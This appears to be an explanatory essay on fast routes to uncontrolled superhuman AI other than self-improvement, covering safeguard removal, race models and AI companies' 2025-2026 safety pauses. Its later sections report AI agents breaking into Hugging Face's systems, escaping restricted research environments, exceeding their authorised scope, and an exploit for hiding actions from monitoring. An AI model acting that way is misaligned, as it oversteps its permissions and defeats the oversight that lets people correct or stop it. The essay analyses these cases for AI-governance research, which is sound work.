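# Routes to uncontrolled superhuman AI within a month, other than recursive self-improvement

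## What a one-month transition means, and which routes to it exist

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI of far greater ability. Its length matters mostly because it limits how people can respond. In thirty days, governments and engineers can do little except carry out plans they already have, whereas thirty years gives governments time to write and revise laws, and engineers time to find faults in one generation of systems and fix them in the next.

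In the best-known account of so short a takeoff, an AI improves itself faster and faster. Other changes can also happen quickly. A company under pressure from rivals may drop its safeguards, the measures that limit what an AI does or who may use it, such as filters, monitoring, isolation and access limits. A system that had little compute (computing power, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations) may gain a large quantity of it. Researchers may find a better method. The worry in each case is that the change leads to a superhuman system and loss of control. A superhuman system is one AI, or a group of AIs working together, that outperforms the best human organisations at most mental work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down the AI.

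The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A month falls between fast and moderate. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, in which self-improvement reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less". LessWrong's wiki entry *ai takeoff* defines the related term "hard takeoff" to include "minutes, days, or months". If days and weeks both count as fast, a month is about the longest a fast takeoff can last.

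*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes four ideas about takeoff that people often assume go together. A fast takeoff happens in a short time. A discontinuous takeoff happens much faster than past trends would have predicted. A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor with far more powerful AI than anyone else. The fourth idea, recursive self-improvement, is one possible cause of a takeoff. A takeoff could be fast but still follow past trends, involve many actors, and be caused by something other than AI-based feedback loops.

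Takeoff also differs from diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. Capabilities could rise sharply inside a laboratory while the economy outside looks the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that outsiders would then see little until the developer decided to release something. A transition that appears to the public to take one month may therefore have taken many.

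### Recursive self-improvement, and a test for the other routes

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a machine better than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

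A month is a demanding deadline even for recursive self-improvement, the route people usually associate with such a fast transition. A 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff, retold in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows why the idea is attractive. In the model, digital researchers work on making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Every doubling after the sixth happens in the last 23 days. But a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture however fast its designers think, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that one trip around many such feedback loops could last months or years.

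A route is distinct from recursive self-improvement if it would still work without any AI doing AI research. A government could give an existing model ten times as many chips, for example, or human researchers could find a training method that gets far more out of the same chips. A route fails this test if its speed depends on each model designing its successor. AI already helps to write the code for new AI systems, so few routes will be wholly free of AI labour in practice, but a route still passes if it doesn't depend on that labour.

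The distinction between recursive self-improvement and other routes is not sharp, because some authors define self-improvement very broadly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and includes gains that quickly fizzle out. By that definition, an ordinary project whose engineers use an AI coding assistant already counts as self-improvement.

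Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, widen the term in another direction. They distinguish three kinds of recursive self-improvement, by analogy with human evolution:

- The genetic kind is AI producing better code and designs for AI.
- The memetic kind works through reused data. A system spends compute on producing proofs, tools or worked solutions, and these help the same system or train the next one. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself while its basic design stayed fixed.
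- The cooperative kind works through division of labour among agents, AI models that act over many steps with tools. Specialisation frees resources, and those resources pay for more agents and further specialisation.

AlphaZero made its own practice data by playing board games, which is not AI research, so under the test self-made practice data belongs with the other routes. Division of labour does too, unless the agents are dividing up AI research. The genetic kind is excluded.

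### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's book offers a formula for the speed of a takeoff:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. The formula is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict anything until we estimate both terms.

Self-improvement raises the ratio of effort to recalcitrance by increasing the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. *Superintelligence 6* lists ways the ratio can also rise well before crossover. Human-level AI would attract interest and investment, which would raise the effort. Recalcitrance might drop because a project can buy more hardware, because the AI can read what human civilisation has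 already written, or because one last insight arrives when everything else is in place. If new money tripled the effort and the last insight halved recalcitrance, progress would be six times as fast, even without any AI doing research.

Some of these gains may already have been made by the time an AI reaches human level. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 6*, one commenter asks why anyone would have a human-level AI that reads at enormous speed but has not yet read most of the internet. Reading is presumably part of how it reached human level. Similarly, a project that could gain so much from cheap chips would probably have bought them earlier. One reply is that the ability to use such resources might itself arrive suddenly, but then that sudden arrival needs an explanation.

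Later evidence supports the objection, at least on reading. Genewein and colleagues note that today's systems can already memorise large parts of the internet, and they cite an estimate that high-quality training text will run out later this decade. It is also doubtful that more money would bring rapid progress. *Superintelligence 6* compares public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around the early 1980s, with several measures of progress in the technologies, and finds surprisingly little relationship. This is one example from a different field, but it is some evidence against assuming that a rush of investment would produce results within weeks.

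A project can make easy gains of this sort only once, and ordinary growth is too slow to replace them within a month. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms, grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 a year, which they round down to ten. Spread evenly, that is about 1.2-fold a month. They call the estimate conservative, but even a hundredfold a year would be less than 1.5-fold a month. A one-month transition without self-improvement therefore needs an untapped source of gains. This could be a hardware overhang, which is a stock of existing chips that could be used for a powerful AI as soon as the software or the permission exists. It could also be an insight that nobody has had yet, or an existing capability that safeguards hold back.

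### Capability, resources and restraint

Bostrom's ratio concerns only how smart a system becomes, so it leaves out capabilities that safeguards hold back. Three things can change within a month: what a system can do, what resources it has, and what restrains it. A better training method changes what the system can do. Resources include chips, money, robots and hired people. Restraints include filters, closed networks, and rules that a person must approve each action.

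Adding resources can make AI systems more capable. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI, each running orders of magnitude faster than today. They find it hard to argue that the copies together would fall short of superintelligence, even though none would be smarter than a person. They also note that human groups gain a good deal from the differences among their members, and that nobody knows how much near-identical copies would gain from working together.

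Luuk divides the matter a little differently, into intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C). Control is the set of actions that an agent can carry out with its permissions, tools, physical access and authorisations, so it takes in some of what counts above as resources and some of what counts as restraint. Each factor gets a score between 0 and 1, and an agent's competence, meaning its impact on the world, is the sum of three pathways:

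*competence = IKC + KC + C*

The first term stands for discovery by intelligence, the second for following known procedures, and the third for the effects of access alone. All three include control, so the sum equals C × (IK + K + 1) and impact rises in proportion to control. For an agent with K at 0.9 and C at 0.1, doubling intelligence from 0.5 to 1 raises impact by about 19 per cent, while raising control from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies impact by nine. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula is a sketch that Luuk supports with plausibility arguments. Control dominates the formula partly because of how Luuk chose the terms.

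Luuk also ran simulations in which an agent looks for improvements by testing hypotheses. Intelligence there is the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. With quick digital tests, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times sooner than an ordinary one. After Luuk added ten steps that needed slow authorisation, its advantage shrank to 2.8 times. The simulation is abstract, and the size of the effect depends on how long an authorisation takes. But the advantage shrinks because each authorisation takes the same time for both agents, which is a larger share of the faster agent's total time. Removing the authorisations would restore the faster agent's lead without making it any smarter.

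Removing a real safeguard works the same way. Suppose a developer spends 18 months training a model that could outperform the best human organisations, and runs it on a closed network, with monitors watching and a person approving every action that reaches the outside world. A rival then announces a release, and managers switch off the monitors and open the network in an afternoon. The model's knowledge is the same that evening as it was in the morning, but it can now act on all of it, and mistakes or hostile moves that somebody would have caught may go through. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives the example of a laboratory that shuts its AI down after noticing that it has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, an attempt nobody would notice without monitoring.

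The transition requires both a superhuman system and loss of control, so it is complete on the later of the two dates. In the example, developing the capability took eighteen months, and losing control might take another week. Whether the transition lasted a week or a year and a half depends on when one starts counting. That week would not be a takeoff in Bostrom's sense, since intelligence did not jump. But it could still seem sudden to people outside the company, who may have had no idea what the model could do until the safeguards came off.

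This route still has strict preconditions. The model must already be at or near superhuman ability, because removing the safeguards from a much weaker model may make it more dangerous but does not produce uncontrolled superhuman AI. The developer must also be unable to restore the safeguards, since otherwise it has not yet lost control.

### The routes

Genewein and colleagues name four pathways from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system about as capable as the median person at most mental tasks, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They set the bar for the latter very high: it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. The pathways are:

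1. scaling, which means more compute, larger models and more data;
2. an algorithmic paradigm shift, such as a wholly new architecture or training procedure;
3. the formation of group agents, in which many AGI systems organise into something like an automated company that can do what no member could do alone;
4. recursive improvement.

The pathways can run in parallel, and progress on one may speed up another. Recursive improvement, at least in its genetic form, fails the test. The others pass, and all concern capability or resources. Genewein and colleagues discuss restraint mainly as a possible bottleneck. Accidents or public backlash might lead to a deliberate slowdown, which economic pressure and international races might then override. But if the capability already exists, removing a restraint can complete a transition by itself. Luuk derives three typical routes from a chain of conditions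 for a fast catastrophe, and one of them is closer to this case because the means of disaster already exist behind a narrow authorisation boundary.

These are the routes, including restraint, that can work without any AI doing AI research. The timings are rough, and several routes have a slow part and a fast part.

| Route | What changes | Natural clock |
|---|---|---|
| A developer drops safeguards under competition | Restraint | Days, once managers decide |
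| A government has safeguards lifted | Restraint | Days for an order, months for a law |
| Existing chips pass to an AI, which then runs faster or in more copies | Resources | Days or weeks; years if somebody must first build the chips |
| People find a better method for existing hardware | Capability | Months or years to find, weeks or months to put to use |
| A system learns from use or from self-made practice | Capability | Days in simple simulations, months or longer in the physical world |
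| An AI gains hired people or robots | Resources | Days for hiring, years for building robots in large numbers |

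## Why competitors cut safety: models of a race

Game theorists have tried to explain why competing developers might cut safety even though an AI disaster would hurt the company that caused it along with everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later authors still extend or dispute.

### A race between two teams

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the project avoids disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 per cent chance of causing one.

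A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. We want the Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices such that neither team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the other team can do one of two things:

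- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake. To make up the gap, it must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just below *s* − Δ.

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1:

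*leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

This matches the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a special case of a broader model, and adds that the laggard's safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's. The laggard's choice matters even though it loses, because if it took more precautions, the leader could do the same without losing its lead, and the laggard would then have a reason to overtake.

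With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. The leader can't be more careful without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.3, the laggard could overtake with a safety level just under 0.2, which is better for the laggard than the 0.15 it would get by losing. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, safety falls to 0.1. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

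The leader's expected payoff here is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1. If they could make a binding agreement to take every precaution, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. So the race can go wrong just because neither team can trust the other to take precautions, even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability matters more than corner-cutting. With *n* teams, the best team's average lead over the second best is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding teams therefore usually shrinks the lead, which reduces safety.

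The result on information is more surprising. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for some sample values:

| Enmity | μ | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because a team then can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones cut safety. If they know everyone's, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close. Which of these two cases is more dangerous depends on enmity and on μ.

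More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but adding teams makes it safer if they know only their own capabilities and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

### Luck, laggards and repeated choices

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a higher score only makes winning more likely, and a parameter they call decisiveness sets how much more likely. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 5, and over 99 per cent of the time if it is 50. When luck plays a large part, cutting safety gains a team little, so teams mostly take fewer risks. With luck included, letting rivals see each other's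 capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races tend to become more decisive as the goal gets closer, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast the remaining work accurately, and they spent far more money to finish quickly. If AI follows the same pattern, the pressure to cut safety will be greatest when developers can see the last steps clearly.

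Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that close races aren't always the most dangerous, contrary to what the formula *lead / enmity* implies. They model states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't gamble unless it catches up. But a bitter rival that is only somewhat behind may cut corners because it has no other way to win, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support: participants who were behind in a simple race game leaned more towards the unsafe option. However, such a game is very different from a decision by a company's board.

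Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can backfire. Suppose a state could deploy a powerful system with a 30 per cent chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5 per cent chance, and it chooses the weaker one. If researchers then halve the danger of the powerful system, the state may decide that 15 per cent is acceptable and switch, which triples the risk it takes.

All of these races end when somebody wins. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms keep choosing how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Meanwhile, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, *g*, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller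 rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard that the firms would face in an all-out race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.
- In between, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

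With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off if both held back. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. This difference of under 2 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

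Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information was dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they see. Real developers can respond, so the newer model seems more realistic on this point.

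In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even the prospect of an existential catastrophe deters no firm from deploying first. A catastrophe does each firm the same harm whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a firm compares deploying first with letting a rival do so. Fudenberg and Koh get a different answer because a firm in their model can reduce the danger by slowing down. Which result applies depends on how much one developer's caution reduces the total risk. That reduction is very small if a rival would build the same system a few weeks later with no more care.

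*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition. In its model, three racing laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. With a common limit on the share of compute used for capability research, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory holds back, this achieves much less than a common limit, because its rivals slow down only partially in response.

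These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so its 18 months is not an estimate of how long any other route would take. The incentives don't depend on that assumption, because each laboratory would still gain from arriving first while bearing only part of the danger it adds.

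### Objections to the race picture

Companies have their own reasons to be careful. Customers want reliable products, courts can award damages, and an accident can ruin a reputation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can stop competition from reducing safety. The two-team model can include liability as a penalty of 0.5, half the value of winning, for whoever causes a disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the same reasoning as before then gives the leader a safety level of 0.65 instead of 0.2.

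That's a large improvement, and I think the objection succeeds for ordinary accidents, but it is weaker for loss of control. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to make it pay. Customers also notice that a product gives wrong answers much sooner than they notice that it might someday resist being shut down.

Another objection is that developers aren't in a race, or needn't be. People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because the benefits may be smaller than they look and racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to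 a moratorium. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

The objection is right that nothing forces competitors to race. In the two-team model, a leader whose rival has little enmity can be almost completely safe. But if each side wants to stop only when the other does, neither will stop unless it believes the other will, so developers can end up racing because they think they are in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. They would do so even if they had misjudged the rival or the value of winning.

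Finally, safety may not slow developers much. The score *c* − *s* assumes that complete safety takes away one full unit of capability. If each unit of safety instead lowers the score by *k* units, the leader's safety becomes lead / (*k* × enmity). With the lead still at 0.1, enmity at 0.5 and *k* at 0.1, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of *k*, which probably differs between safeguards. A filter that blocks a few dangerous requests has little effect on speed. A rule that a person must approve each action slows the system down by design, and three months of testing delays release by three months. Safety research also needs chips that could otherwise train a stronger model. A developer under pressure would want to drop the safeguards that slow it most first.

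### From a static model to a change within weeks

The two-team model does not include time. The teams choose their safety levels once, and the equilibrium is the same whether they take a day or ten years to reach it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might get there gradually, with each cutting safety a little in response to the other's last cut. If teams make each cut only after a rival releases its next product, this could take years, so safety would collapse within a month only if something changed suddenly.

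The lead could shrink. With an enmity of 0.5, a developer with a lead of 0.4 has an equilibrium safety level of 0.8. If a rival's release shows that the lead is really 0.1, the equilibrium level drops to 0.2 that day, although the developer's own technology hasn't changed. Fudenberg and Koh describe an even sharper change. Their firms can sustain restraint by threatening to race at full speed if the other side stops holding back, so evidence that a rival has secretly been racing would end the restraint at once.

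Emery-Xu and colleagues give two historical examples of how governments react to news of this kind. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was working on a satellite but underestimated its progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower made the delayed American programme a priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months. Governments can react the same way to false news. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

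In the Sputnik case, changing priorities was quick but getting a rocket to fly took months. A developer that already has a powerful model doesn't have to build anything to relax its precautions. Its safety framework, the published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, is a company document, so managers can rewrite it in a day unless a law or contract prevents them.

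Only some of what these models call safety can disappear quickly. In Gan's model, a month of safety research at the normal rate lowers the danger from every later system by about 8 per cent, so skipping a month makes later systems only slightly more dangerous. Monitoring, access limits and human approval, by contrast, stop providing protection as soon as somebody switches them off.

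## What AI companies did with their safeguards under competition

The public records of two American companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer a test of these models. The companies compete closely, and both changed their safeguards several times between April 2025 and November 2026. They loosened their written commitments first and cited their rivals as a reason. Most of the pauses and delays came after July 2026, although the companies still faced competition.

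### Commitments that loosened

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor, under earlier versions Anthropic would stop training if a model reached a capability threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this rule with more flexible responses. According to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

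Anthropic explained its reasons publicly. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine, as quoted by PC Gamer, that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy document adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

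A further reason is the incentive that the old rule created. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, explains that crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. A strict rule like this can become less effective even if its text doesn't change. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps, risk reports and a list of measures that it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risks low.

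Under the new policy, Anthropic's caution depends on the size of its lead, as in the two-team race. The policy presumably took months to write, but it replaced the old rule on a single day. The switch changed the limit on the models that Anthropic might train next. It didn't make any existing model less guarded that day, because a pledge to pause doesn't filter or monitor what a model does.

OpenAI had adopted a similar condition ten months earlier. The April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

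OpenAI reasons that once a careless rival has released a dangerous capability, OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm. The firms in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reason in much the same way. The last condition prevents two companies that each promise to stay stricter than the other from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But a third company that has promised nothing could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, so how soon it weakens its requirements after a rival's release depends on how long its managers take to check.

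Developers can also cut safety work without changing their rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to look for dangers in new models, down from months. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation probably saved some time, but it helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for. Such cuts take effect with the next release, and outsiders learn of them only if someone discloses them.

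### Pauses in training and release

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. Axios reported that the pause covered the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

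The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which is half the 22 days between the restart and its announcement.

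During the eleven days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed. The Straits Times also reports that a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

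OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release directly deprived OpenAI of a product, whereas a training pause sets a company back only if it can't make up the time. OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, describes the September pause as a real competitive setback too.

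Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic had also built a system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks apparent attempts to escape, and alerts a person. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. A developer with such tools can restrain a model in less than an hour, provided the tools detect the problem.

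### Two essays and a reply

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks a more capable swarm of agents could have turned into a catastrophe. Calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

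His plan had three steps. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched that commitment the same day, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Three days later, Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down* (Constantin, 2026).

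On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier development. He also announced voluntary measures by Anthropic. The company had delayed the start of pre-training (the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable successors.

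Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long, though Amodei says it may grow. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. However, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

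*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between about 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months. By pausing, Anthropic was therefore giving up a large share of any lead it had over its American rivals, and a much smaller share of the American lead over China.

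A few hours after the essay, OpenAI published a statement in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI improves. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes their reason, which is that an AI vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if its builders have aligned it perfectly.

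The waiting period would do little about the other routes to a one-month transition. A company could keep a new model away from research on its successors for 90 days but give it ten times as many chips or open its closed network on the second day. The power to block training or deployment would matter more for these routes. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

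### Competition, incidents and self-interest

Competition pushes against safety, as people at AI companies have repeatedly said. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Kaplan also cited competition to explain dropping the pledge to pause. But competition can't fully explain the companies' decisions, because the same companies tightened their safeguards a few months later while competing with the same rivals.

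Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms keep choosing how fast to develop, fits this mixed record better than a model of a race in which each team chooses once. The Hugging Face attack plausibly raised managers' estimate of the hazard, which favours restraint in the model. Altman's quick reply to Amodei also looks like that of a firm willing to hold back if its rival does. One exchange of promises is weak evidence, though, since promising is far easier than holding back.

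Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do so, he says, other companies take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice to fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance. Embedded evaluation is the clearest case in this period of one company copying another's safeguard, but thezvi thinks the companies have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

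Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses well. The August and September pauses each followed a containment failure and ended within weeks. Incidents explain Anthropic's delays less well. Amodei insists that no incident or suspected incident caused the November delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, cites his statement that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic therefore began holding back a finished model in February, the same month it weakened its written rule by dropping its pledge to pause, and long before the attack on Hugging Face.

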